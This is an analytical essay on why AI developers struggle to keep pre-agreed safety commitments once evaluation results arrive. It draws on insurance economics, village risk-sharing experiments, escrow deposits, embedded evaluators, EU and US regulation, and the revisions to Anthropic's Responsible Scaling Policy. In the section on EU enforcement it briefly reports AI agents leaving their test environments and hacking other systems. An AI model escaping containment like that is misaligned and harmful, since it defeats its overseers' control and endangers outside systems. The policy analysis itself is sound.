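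The Huntington study shows that people act on what they learn. Its 2009 simulation suggested that too few people had such clear genetic information to disrupt the market, so secrecy did more good than harm. But that estimate could change a great deal if tests began to predict Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease reliably.

Copying these laws for AI evaluations would be a mistake. Letting a developer see its own results while barring rivals from asking about them would recreate the case in which the two labs never reached a deal because only one knew the odds.

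### Tests in the laboratory

Few laboratory experiments have tested the Hirshleifer effect directly. A good one would have pairs bargain over how to share an uncertain prize. Some pairs would learn who had won before they bargained, and others afterwards. The experimenter would enforce every agreement, so that any difference between the two groups came only from when they learned the result.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment based on genetic testing in Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla's *How is the Trade-off between Adverse Selection and Discrimination Risk Affected...* (2017). The experiment compared a rule that makes people show their insurer any genetic test result with one that lets them hide it. To see how the rules differ, consider an invented case in which half of all people have a 60% chance of an illness that costs 100, and the other half have a 20% chance. Everyone who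 might be in the first group also spends 4 on prevention, which people in the second group don't need.

Someone who skips the test pays an average premium of 40 and spends 4 on prevention, for a total of 44. If people must disclose their results, someone who takes the test pays either 64 or 20, which averages 42. The test saves 2 on average, but it replaces a sure cost with a large gamble. If people can hide bad results, the test looks far better, because a person with a good result pays 20 and a person with a bad one keeps quiet and pays the same as people who skipped the test. But as more people hide bad results, the insurer has to raise the premium for everyone who claims not to know their risk.

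Participants in the experiment chose between sure payments and lotteries that matched these options, without seeing the words "gene" or "insurance". The choices covered four costs of taking the test and five numbers of people hiding bad results. Most participants declined the test when they would have had to disclose the result, even when the test was cheap. More took it when they could hide the result.

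Bardey and colleagues then let the premium adjust to the number of people hiding results. Support for the rule that allows hiding did not consistently rise as the test got cheaper. A cheaper test makes testing more attractive, but it also means more people in the pool are hiding bad results, which raises the premium for those who stay untested.

The experiment supports one part of Hirshleifer's argument, that people will give up useful information to avoid a gamble over the price they pay. It also suggests a risk that AI developers who must publish every result will run fewer tests. But the participants chose alone, so none of them had to persuade a lucky partner to share. Few studies have tested how often people fail to agree once they know who has won.

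### From insurance pools to AI developers

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with an independent 30% chance of losing 100. It expects to pay out 300,000, and the actual total will usually be within about 3% of that, so it does not need to know which customers will have losses. Two AI developers are too few to rely on such an average, so whatever one receives, the other has to pay.

This is less of an obstacle than it seems when the news is about standing. When A and B agreed to split 125 units, the winner was certain to have the money, because one developer's loss was the other's gain. News about danger is more like the hurricane, because it can hurt every developer at once. No contract among the developers can spread that loss, although they can still agree to make it less likely. Hendren's calculations for Massachusetts assume no shared risk of this kind.

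Insurers also know the odds far better than anyone negotiating AI safety commitments does. Oster and colleagues could calculate that a policy returns $2.40 for every dollar paid because doctors had recorded how long people with Huntington disease spend in nursing homes. There is no such record of which company first crosses a capability threshold.

The odds of winning would also depend on the contract. A developer can improve its odds by hiring more researchers or buying more chips, and a deal to split the winnings gives it less reason to do either. If it refuses to sign, a rival may become alarmed and work faster. A premium calculated from past races could therefore be wrong as soon as the developers signed. By contrast, buying an insurance policy does not change whether the buyer inherited the Huntington mutation, or make other people more likely to fall ill.

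Private information does more damage when there are only a few parties. In the Huntington simulation, the insurer could keep operating until about 2.5% of the population knew they would need care, whereas if one of two developers has seen its evaluation results, half the parties are already informed.

Insurers can cope with customers who know their own risk without signing them up early. They ask questions and check records, and Hendren could find no private knowledge among the people who pass these checks. Developers could similarly let an evaluator examine their models before negotiating. Many people also get insurance through an employer, regardless of what they know about their own health. More than 30% of American private-sector workers have group disability insurance, while only 3% have bought their own. A government might get a similar result by making a safety agreement a condition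 of something every developer wants, such as public contracts.

The crop insurance deadline is harder to copy for AI commitments. Crops have a season, so everyone can see whether a March 15 deadline is too late. AI developers test their models all year, and each result gives some hint of the next. A government could set a similar deadline by requiring developers to file their commitments before they start a large training run. They would still know how their last model had done, as a farmer in March knows how wet the winter was, but they would know less than after the run.

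How well the comparison with insurance works also depends on what the developers are promising. A deal to share gains is very close to insurance, so the lesson from Massachusetts applies directly. Valuing the equal split between A and B after the result would count only a transfer from one to the other and miss what both would have paid for the deal beforehand. A promise to delay a dangerous model is different because the safety it brings is worth as much after the developers learn where they stand as it was before.

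Insurance customers also pay their premiums before the storm, and regulators require insurers to hold enough money to cover claims. Developers would have neither safeguard, so one that came out ahead in the evaluations would have to give something up after learning the results.

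## What makes a party keep its promise after the result goes against it?

Agreeing before the results are known gets a developer to sign, but it does not change what the developer loses by keeping its promise afterward. If A turns out to be the leader in the two-lab example, it still loses 4 by keeping its word, because the delay sets it back 10 and brings it a benefit of only 6. Economists call this limited commitment, meaning that a party can walk away once keeping the agreement would leave it worse off than breaking it.

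A will keep its promise only if it would lose at least 4 by breaking it. The loss could come from a fine, a forfeited deposit, or B refusing to cooperate at later thresholds.

### What later rounds are worth

Suppose the labs expect a long series of thresholds, with even odds each time, and B will never delay for A again if A breaks its promise. Each later round is worth 1 to A on average. If A's discount factor (the value now of one unit in the next round) is 0.8, the later rounds are worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4. That is just enough for A to keep its promise, and a lab with a lower discount factor will break it.

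This calculation depends heavily on the odds staying even.

| A's chance of crossing each later threshold first | Value of each later round to A | Lowest discount factor at which A keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 55% | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 58% | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0 | None |

At 60%, the later rounds are worth nothing to A, so the deal fails however patient A is. A lab that has just crossed one threshold first has some reason to expect to cross the next one first too, so the result that makes the promise burdensome can also remove A's reason for keeping it.

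The discount factor must also include the chance that there will be no next round. If a lab discounts the next round by 5% and sees a 20% chance that the race will be over by then, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is too low for it to keep its promise even at 50–50 odds. A founder who expects the next model to settle the race has almost no future cooperation to lose by breaking a promise.

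Evidence of danger can make a promise easier to keep. If the result also raises the value of each delay from 6 to 8, A loses only 2 by complying and expects to gain 3 from each later round, so a discount factor of 0.4 is enough for A to keep its promise.

A penalty can make up for a lack of patience. With a discount factor of 0.6, the later rounds are worth 1.5 to the lab, so a penalty of 2.5 is enough to offset a gain of 4 from breaking the promise. But the lab must also expect to get caught. If half of all breaches went unnoticed and there were no later rounds, the penalty would have to be 8.

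Paying the leader gives the other lab a reason to break its promise. With the payment of 5 from whichever lab crosses second, A gains 1 by delaying, but B could enjoy the extra safety and then refuse to pay. Refusing would save B 5 but lose it later rounds worth 1 each, so B will keep its promise only if its discount factor is at least 0.83, slightly more than A needed without the payment. The labs could reduce B's temptation by having it pay in instalments during the delay, or remove it by having B pay beforehand.

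### When a smaller promise survives

Much of the theory comes from research on villages where people help one another through bad years without a court to enforce the arrangement. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, worked out how much help such villagers can rely on when the only punishment is exclusion from future help. The risk is that a villager who has had a good year, and is supposed to give, might break the arrangement.

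For example, each year either A or B gets 100 units and the other gets 25, with even odds. To keep to an equal split, the winner has to hand over 37.5 units, which it will do only if its discount factor is at least 0.84. At a discount factor of 0.75, the equal split fails, but the two can still sustain a deal in which the winner hands over 15. If the discount factor is below two-thirds, they cannot sustain any transfer.

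In Coate and Ravallion's arrangements, what people give depends only on how everyone did this year. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) allowed the terms to also depend on the past, so a lucky member who might otherwise leave can get a better share in later years. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) tested a model of this kind on records from three Indian villages. The model explained how households' consumption responded to changes in their income, but not how consumption differed between households.

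A safety deal is harder to scale down than a payment. If halving the delay halves both its cost and its benefit, A still needs a discount factor of 0.8. A shorter delay makes the promise easier to keep only if the first part of the delay provides most of the benefit. Suppose the first half costs A 5 and gives each lab 4 of the 6 units of safety. A then loses 1 by complying and expects 1.5 from each later round, so a discount factor of 0.4 is enough. Labs that can't trust each other to wait six months might trust each other to wait three if the most useful safety work comes first.

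Larger groups have another problem, because some members can leave together. *Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* (Broer, 2015) finds that insurance groups are much smaller when households can do this. Similarly, two leading labs could abandon a deal among five and keep cooperating with each other, so the prospect of losing the other three might not deter them much.

### Paying before the news arrives

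Insurance companies face this problem when a customer's health turns out better than expected. Suppose every customer costs 10 to cover this year. Next year half will still cost 10, and the other half, whose health will have worsened, will cost 50. A policy that charges 10 now and the average of 30 next year looks fair at signing. But next year the healthy half can buy cover elsewhere for 10, so they leave, and the insurer has to charge the rest 50.

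If the insurer charges 30 this year and 10 next year, it collects the same total, and the healthy customers stay because nobody will offer them a lower price. Economists call this front-loading. The extra 20 that each customer pays at the start covers those who fall ill. A customer who can afford only 10 extra gets half the protection and pays 30 instead of 50 after falling ill.

Hendel and Lizzeri (2003), in *The Role of Commitment in Dynamic Contracts*, found this pattern in American life insurance, using data that listed every future premium in each contract. All the contracts were front-loaded. Those with more front-loading lost fewer customers and had lower total premiums over the period of cover, which suggests that healthier people stayed in them. An earlier version from 2000 estimated that long-term contracts with level premiums insure almost completely against reclassification risk.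 Customers who already planned to stay may have chosen front-loaded contracts, which could explain some of the difference in departures, but the theory predicts all of these patterns.

Front-loading works less well in long-term care insurance. A typical customer buys a policy at about 67 and enters a nursing home, if ever, about 15 years later. For many of those years they pay more than their risk justifies, and they usually get nothing back if they cancel. Even so, about 7% of policies lapse each year while the customer is alive.

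In *Dynamic Inefficiencies in Insurance Markets*, Finkelstein, McGarry and Sufi (2005) used a national survey of older Americans to follow 3,649 people who had held long-term care insurance, 987 of whom had dropped it. After adjusting for what an insurer would have known about each person, they found that those who dropped their cover were about 35% less likely than those who kept it to enter a nursing home later.

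At least some customers seem to have dropped their policies because they had learned they were at lower risk. People with insurance might also use nursing homes more because someone else pays, so Finkelstein and colleagues compared people who dropped a policy and bought another with people who went without. Those who still had insurance were no more likely to enter a nursing home. Other customers probably left because they had run short of money or regretted buying, since many cancelled too soon after the purchase to have learned much about their health.

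### Customers who can leave and insurers who can't

Germany has the world's largest private market for lifelong health insurance, with 8.8 million customers. An insurer can refuse an applicant or charge more for poor health, but once it has sold a policy, it can never cancel it or raise that customer's premium because they have fallen ill. The customer can still leave. Young customers pay more than they cost, and the law requires insurers to save part of the money for their old age.

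Atal, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Health Insurance*, combined seven years of claims from 620,000 customers of one German insurer with decades of household income data. They estimated that replacing the existing contract, which is simple and binds only one side, with the theoretically best one would raise welfare by 0 to 7%, and by less than 4% under plausible assumptions. A simple one-sided contract can therefore come close to the best possible.

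The German market also depends on strict rules. A federal agency approves how insurers calculate premiums, and people who have left the public system can rarely return. The people eligible for private cover are mostly civil servants, high earners and the self-employed, many of whom can afford to pay extra while they are young.

Ghili, Handel and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Long-Term Health Insurance Contracts*, used data from Utah to estimate what such contracts could achieve in the United States. They measured how much the best long-term contract would close the gap between buying a new policy each year and having complete insurance without being able to borrow.

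| Health at age 25 | Gap closed with flat income | Gap closed with steeply rising income |
|---|---|---|
| Healthiest | 99.4% | 95.1% |
| Sickest | 29.1% | 7.6% |

In this table, "flat income" means income after expected medical costs. The sickest customers gain little because their current premiums leave them no money to pay extra, and because their bad news came before the contracts could insure against it.

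People whose incomes rise steeply also dislike front-loading, because it takes money when they have the least. AI developers are in a similar position if they expect most of their profits later and need their money now for chips and staff. Ghili and colleagues also found that making it costly to switch insurers can improve these contracts, because customers who would lose a lot by leaving in effect promise more firmly to stay.

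*Time-Consistent Health Insurance* (Cochrane, 1995) suggested that insurers pay customers when their risk changes instead of trying to keep them. Someone who develops a long-term illness gets a lump sum equal to the increase in all their future premiums, and can then buy cover from any insurer. In the example with premiums of 10 for healthy people and 50 for ill people, a customer would pay 10 for this year's cover and another 20 for a promise of 40 if they fell ill. Cochrane later proposed putting the lump sum in an account that people can use only for premiums, according to the blog Healthcare Economist.

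Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015) noted in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges* that this kind of scheme works fully only if both customers and insurers can commit to the payments they will owe, "perhaps through bonding", which means posting money in advance.

Their own study examined a different solution: preventing insurers from charging sick people more. It used three years of medical claims and insurance choices from a large employer's staff to simulate a market with two plans, one covering about 90% of costs and the other about 60%. When insurers had to ignore health, adverse selection drove everyone into the less generous plan, a loss worth $619 a year to each person. When insurers could sort people into four groups by health, someone with typical caution and a steady income would pay $3,082 a year from age 25 to 65 to avoid the risk of being reclassified.

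By this estimate, the loss from reclassification is about five times the loss from adverse selection. The figures come from a simulation of one employer's staff, and the gap narrows if incomes rise with age. The simulation assumes that everybody buys one of the two plans, because of a legal requirement or a large enough subsidy. Healthy people can't leave, so nobody has to rely on their promise to stay. A voluntary AI safety deal does rely on such promises, and a law that bound every developer would remove that weakness.

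### Winners who could walk away

The experiment closest to the developers' situation took place in 23 Zimbabwean villages. Barr (2003, *Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information*) invited 678 people to choose among six gambles, ranging from a safe 100 Zimbabwean dollars to an even chance of 400 or nothing. A day's casual work paid about 200. The participants played once, then had about a day to prepare for a second round.

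In most villages, people could spend that day forming groups that would share all their winnings equally. In some of these villages, nobody could leave a group after the second round's results. In others, people could leave once they knew their own result, either by telling the researchers in secret or by raising a hand in front of the whole meeting.

| Could people leave after seeing their result? | Stayed out of groups | Largest group | Winners who left |
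|---|---|---|---|
| No | 31% | 12 | Not possible |
| Yes, in secret | 59% | 10 | 7 of 32 |
| Yes, in public | 68% | 5 | 1 of 34 |

The possibility of others leaving did more harm than actual departures. Most winners kept their promise even when they could have broken it in secret, yet nearly twice as many people stayed out of groups when secret exit was possible. Members of the groups that did form were also less confident. When nobody could leave, more than a quarter of people chose one of the two riskiest gambles, which paid the most on average, compared with 10 to 13% when people could leave.

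Public exit almost stopped winners from leaving, but it also made groups smaller. The difference in group size is clearer than the difference in the share of people who stayed out (59% versus 68%), which is too small to mean much. Barr suggested that people feared conflict with a neighbour who broke a promise, or didn't trust themselves to resist temptation and wanted to avoid the shame. *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information* (Barr and Genicot, 2008), the published study of the experiment, adds that punishing a neighbour also hurts whoever does it.

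Barr could compare the groups in five of the villages with records of who had helped whom in real life. In four of them the groups resembled the real networks, although the statistical evidence was fairly weak. The numbers of winners who left are also small, and people may have refused to form groups with anyone they expected to leave.

AI developers have much more at stake than a day or two's wages, and they aren't neighbours who will need each other's help after a bad harvest. They would therefore probably stay less often than the winners, 78% of whom stayed even though they could leave secretly. The effect on joining seems more likely to carry over. A developer that expects its rivals to leave after a good result has little reason to sign beforehand, so weak enforcement can prevent early agreements as well as break them.

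### Deposits

Under front-loading, developers would pay something before the result arrives. Each of the two labs could deposit 4 units in escrow with a neutral third party, which holds the money until both have met the terms. If lab A crosses the threshold first, it gets its deposit back if it delays and loses it if it refuses. Delaying would also cost A 4 units, so a deposit slightly above 4 would make keeping the promise the better choice.

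Karaivanov (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment*, finds that a large enough deposit of this kind allows full insurance even if members could otherwise walk away, and that a small one still improves the deal. In the example where A and B split 125 units every year, each needed a discount factor of at least 0.84 to keep to an equal split. If each deposits 25 units first and loses them by leaving, 0.65 is enough.

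The deposit costs the lab whatever extra it could have earned by using the money itself. If that is 10% a year, and 4 units stay in escrow for two years, the lab gives up about 0.8 units, which is most of the 1 unit it expects to gain by signing. Labs that are short of cash might refuse for this reason alone, as Ghili and colleagues' results for people with rising incomes suggest.

It is also hard to guess how large the deposit should be. A lab that turns out to be far ahead might earn much more by breaking its promise than anyone expected when it made the deposit. Depositing the lab's own shares would partly solve this, because the shares would probably gain value if the lab came out ahead. The lab also wouldn't have to lock up cash, although investors might object to losing part of the company.

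Cochrane's scheme suggests that parties could add money to escrow as news arrives. Suppose whichever of A and B leads must eventually pay the other 37.5. If tests raise A's chance of leading from 50% to 60%, its expected net payment rises from zero to 7.5, and at 80% it is 22.5. If A tops up its escrow to match at each step, and adds the last 15 if it does lead, no single payment exceeds 15. Labs that have promised a delay could similarly increase their deposits as their models approach the threshold. They could still quit at any step, but they would lose whatever they had already paid.

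Somebody must also decide who receives a forfeited deposit. Paying it to the rival compensates the rival for part of the danger but gives it a reason to invent breaches. Paying it to a charity or a government avoids that incentive.

Deposits don't deter a lab from lying about its evaluation results. Karaivanov found that prepayment brings no improvement when a member can hide its good luck, because the member pays the same deposit whether or not it later tells the truth. A lab whose model had crossed the threshold could report that it was still below and collect its deposit. The escrow agent would need an independent way to check whether the model had crossed the threshold.

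### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every leading developer admit a team of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026).

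Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

This arrangement addresses the part of the problem that deposits can't. If evaluators raised the chance of catching a breach from 50% to 90%, the penalty needed to deter one would fall from 8 to about 4.4. The evaluators could also tell the escrow agent whether a lab had crossed the threshold and whether it was delaying.

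Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but bank supervisors have more power because they work for an authority that can punish the bank. An evaluator from a nonprofit can report that a company has broken its promise but can't force the company to keep it. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, perhaps just when a result makes their presence inconvenient. Asking them to leave would at least be a warning to the other parties, and a contract could treat it as a breach.

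Companies that choose their own evaluators may also prefer lenient ones. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that governments require developers to use outside evaluators and disclose their results. The Decoder reports that the proposal would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the company, and that a system for rating and assigning them would prevent developers from choosing the most lenient one. The proposal also includes civil penalties for false statements and the authority to block risky models.

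### Courts, fines and the power to block a model

Unlike villagers, developers can sign a contract and sue. If A refused to delay, it would gain 4 and B would lose safety worth 6, so a court that made A pay B the full 6 would give A sufficient reason to comply. But B would have to prove what the lost safety was worth, and the race might be over before the court ruled. The labs could make damages easier to prove by naming a reasonable sum in the contract, but they would first need to know that the contract was legal. Amodei expects that some of the most helpful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

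A public regulator can act whether or not B sues. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

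A fine of 3% of annual revenue can be too small to make a developer keep a promise to hold back a model. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in a fifth of its annual revenue. Holding the model back for three months would cost it 5% of a year's revenue if it never recovered the missed sales, so it would save money by releasing the model and paying the fine. The power to keep a model off the European market is a stronger threat, because the developer would lose the European sales it broke its promise to make.

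A promise to delay is safer if it overlaps with a duty under the EU's AI Act, because the Commission enforces those duties but not private deals between developers. It may soon become clearer whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing, The Next Web noted in October in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*.

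California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for failing to follow it. The state can therefore enforce a company's own policy. But the fine is tiny compared with the sales at stake, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

Congress has not passed anything comparable. As of December 4, 2026, none of the three major proposals from its members on the most advanced AI had become law, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

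The proposals differ in how far they would bind developers beyond their own promises. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so a developer that crossed a threshold first could not decide on its own to sell the model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for several generations of models to appear.

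The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pairing the inspectors with someone who can act on their findings. A rule like this would also bind companies that never signed a deal, including any that waited for a good result and then refused to sign. But a government can change its mind too, and the leading developer will have more money and more reason to lobby after it wins.

### Customers, staff and insurers

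Customers could punish a developer for breaking a promise by leaving, but they usually benefit from the breach because they get a better model sooner. A hospital or bank might still care, since it would suffer if the model proved unsafe. Large buyers could write the promise into their contracts, with the right to cancel and get a refund if the developer abandons it. If such customers brought a lab 5 units of profit and would all use that right, they could enforce the deal in the two-lab example by themselves. A government is probably the best candidate for this role because it buys a lot and also bears part of the risk.

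Employees may have more influence. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks people who join because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, and the practices it concerns are easy to adopt compared with giving up a lead. A result that puts a company ahead may also make employees who own shares richer and less willing to resign over a broken promise.

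Insurers could raise a developer's premium or withdraw its liability cover if it drops a safeguard. They would have a financial reason to check that the safeguard is still in place, and they could charge more for higher risk without proving that harm had occurred. The threat matters only if the developer would otherwise have to pay for the damage itself. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them more reason to buy cover. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt both it and the developer, so premiums would understate the danger that the promise was meant to reduce.

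## What happened to developers' if-then commitments when results came in?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first if-then commitments in 2023 and 2024, when their models still seemed to be below the thresholds. Since 2025, some models have reached a threshold or come so close that nobody can be sure whether they have. The companies' responses are the best available evidence on whether developers keep promises they made before knowing the results.

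The developers' record is evidence about whether they keep promises, but not about whether they would trade them, because each company adopted its policy alone. In the two-lab model, when only A makes a promise, A loses 4 if it crosses the threshold first and gains nothing if B does. At even odds, A has an expected loss of 2, whereas the mutual deal would give it an expected gain of 1. A company that adopts such a policy anyway must want something else from it, such as a good reputation or influence over future laws.

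### Agreeing on the trigger

Anyone who wanted developers to slow down immediately in 2024 first had to convince them that AI would soon be dangerous. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky avoided that argument by asking people to agree only on what would trigger a slowdown. A delay is also easier to accept in advance, because someone who sees a one in twenty chance that a model will ever cross the threshold expects only a twentieth of the delay's full burden. If a model does cross it, the developer faces the full burden. Earlier doubts don't make the commitment any easier to keep at that point, and some signatories will be surprised by how much they have to give up.

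In Karnofsky's sample timeline, companies would experiment with voluntary commitments for a year or two. Industry bodies would then write formal standards, outside auditors would check compliance, and governments would finally regulate based on what had proved practical. He also thought that nobody would ever be able to completely rule out that a model had a dangerous ability. This was a serious weakness of if-then commitments, because people who set aside their disagreement about the danger to agree on a trigger can have the same disagreement later about whether a model has reached it.

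The sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each would set its thresholds with input from its home government, explain how it had chosen them, and monitor how close its models were to reaching them.

The companies set no penalty for missing their deadlines. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety policy in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. Gallagher reports this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that records changes to companies' safety policies. The article is a critic's account, but it includes some of the companies' replies.

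### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) took effect in September 2023 and sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as succeeding at half of a listed set of tasks.

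Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe. It also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. Anthropic said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, that it was adopting its own policy "unilaterally" and that the promise to pause was perhaps the most notable part.

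In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models, because a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone always understood the promise to depend on what rivals did.

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times before a major rewrite in 2026. The changelog in version 3.4 (2026) gives a reason for each change.

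| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that reached the self-replication threshold would get more tests, instead of automatically getting ASL-3 safeguards | The abilities first listed did not call for ASL-3 safeguards |
| October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels |
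| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks were a likelier route to misuse |

All of these reasons are plausible, and all of the changes made the policy easier to keep. Anthropic also added obligations, including a new threshold in 2024 for models that can speed up AI research. But its page of policy updates admitted that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The delay was trivial, but part of Anthropic's remedy was to extend the deadline from three months to six.

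Anthropic made the change concerning insiders in the same month that it first had to meet the ASL-3 standard. In the changelog, it attributes the change to the nature of the threat. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives a more practical explanation. Some people at the company had thought the standard was supposed to stop even skilled technical staff with authorised access from stealing a model, and he considers that unrealistic in the time they had. If he is right, the difficulty of complying explains the change at least as well as any new evidence does.

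Karnofsky's account is unusually useful but not neutral. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, led the rewrite, and is married to the company's president.

### A threshold that nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Its policy by then required the stronger safeguards whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* said that further tests might allow it to remove them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, chief scientist Jared Kaplan said the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist build a far more destructive weapon, so "we want to bias towards caution".

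Anthropic ran extra AI systems that checked users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These checks used a moderate amount of additional computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also had more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the model's weights, and limits on how fast data could leave the secure systems made the weights harder to steal because they are so large.

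Much of the work was persuading busy people in different departments to accommodate it, and deciding which customers deserved exemptions. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without the policy or one very like it, but he is much less sure that the result was worth the effort.

The early promise also gave Anthropic time to prepare, as he had argued in 2024 that it would. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started putting the safeguards in place when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them.

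Some critics thought that Anthropic had gone back on its word, since it had dropped the promise to define ASL-4 tests first. In the discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader accepted that the commitment had changed but wondered whether the company had technically broken it, since it was only treating the model as if it had reached ASL-3. This was open to dispute because the policy had no provision for a model whose level was unknown.

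Nine months later, it was still unclear how much biological risk the models posed. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. Developers have usually released stronger models by the time such a trial ends.

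Anthropic kept a smaller promise in February 2026. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 two weeks before it rewrote the whole policy. It had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that capability was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgment than it would have liked.

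### Version 3

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the promise to pause even if other companies did not. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outsiders must review in some circumstances.

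Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a single company might be unable to implement the safeguards for the higher levels, since the research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the point of the policy.

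Karnofsky is blunter about the financial pressure. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Announcing this would have obliged the company to pause or slow down, which could have been extremely damaging to it while achieving, he thought, "little discernible public benefit". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not believe that this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted the pressure gone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also reports this perverse incentive as one of the justifications for the change.

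Committing early gives a developer a reason to want a test result below the threshold, a drawback that the simple models leave out. In the two-lab model, lab A loses 4 if it has to comply, so it avoids that loss if the test puts its AI model just below the threshold. A developer that has promised nothing has less reason to want a particular result. The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the developer run the test.

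The evidence was just as ambiguous in 2025, when Anthropic adopted the safeguards, so ambiguous thresholds can't fully explain the withdrawal. The main difference is how burdensome the commitment was. Anthropic says it could implement ASL-3 alone "at reasonable costs", whereas the next level might have meant stopping for years. This fits the prediction that a party will leave a commitment once keeping it becomes burdensome.

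The timing doesn't quite fit, however. No Anthropic model had crossed the higher thresholds when the company changed its policy, and Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, before ASL-3 came into use. Anthropic gave up its commitment based on a forecast. One reason Karnofsky gives for not waiting is that a company that drops its promise at the last moment sends rivals a worse signal than one that revises it on principle. That may be true, but it also gives a party that expects a bad result good reason to withdraw before the result arrives.

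Karnofsky also denies that the pause was a good idea that had merely become too damaging to Anthropic. He says some companies close behind Anthropic would have seen a pause as an opportunity and might have found it easier to raise money and hire. The policy itself includes a similar argument, that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the two-lab model, b would then be close to zero or even negative, and even a lab that cared only about safety would refuse to pause. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic decided against a pause because of the harm to itself or the small benefit to everyone else, since both lead to the same choice.

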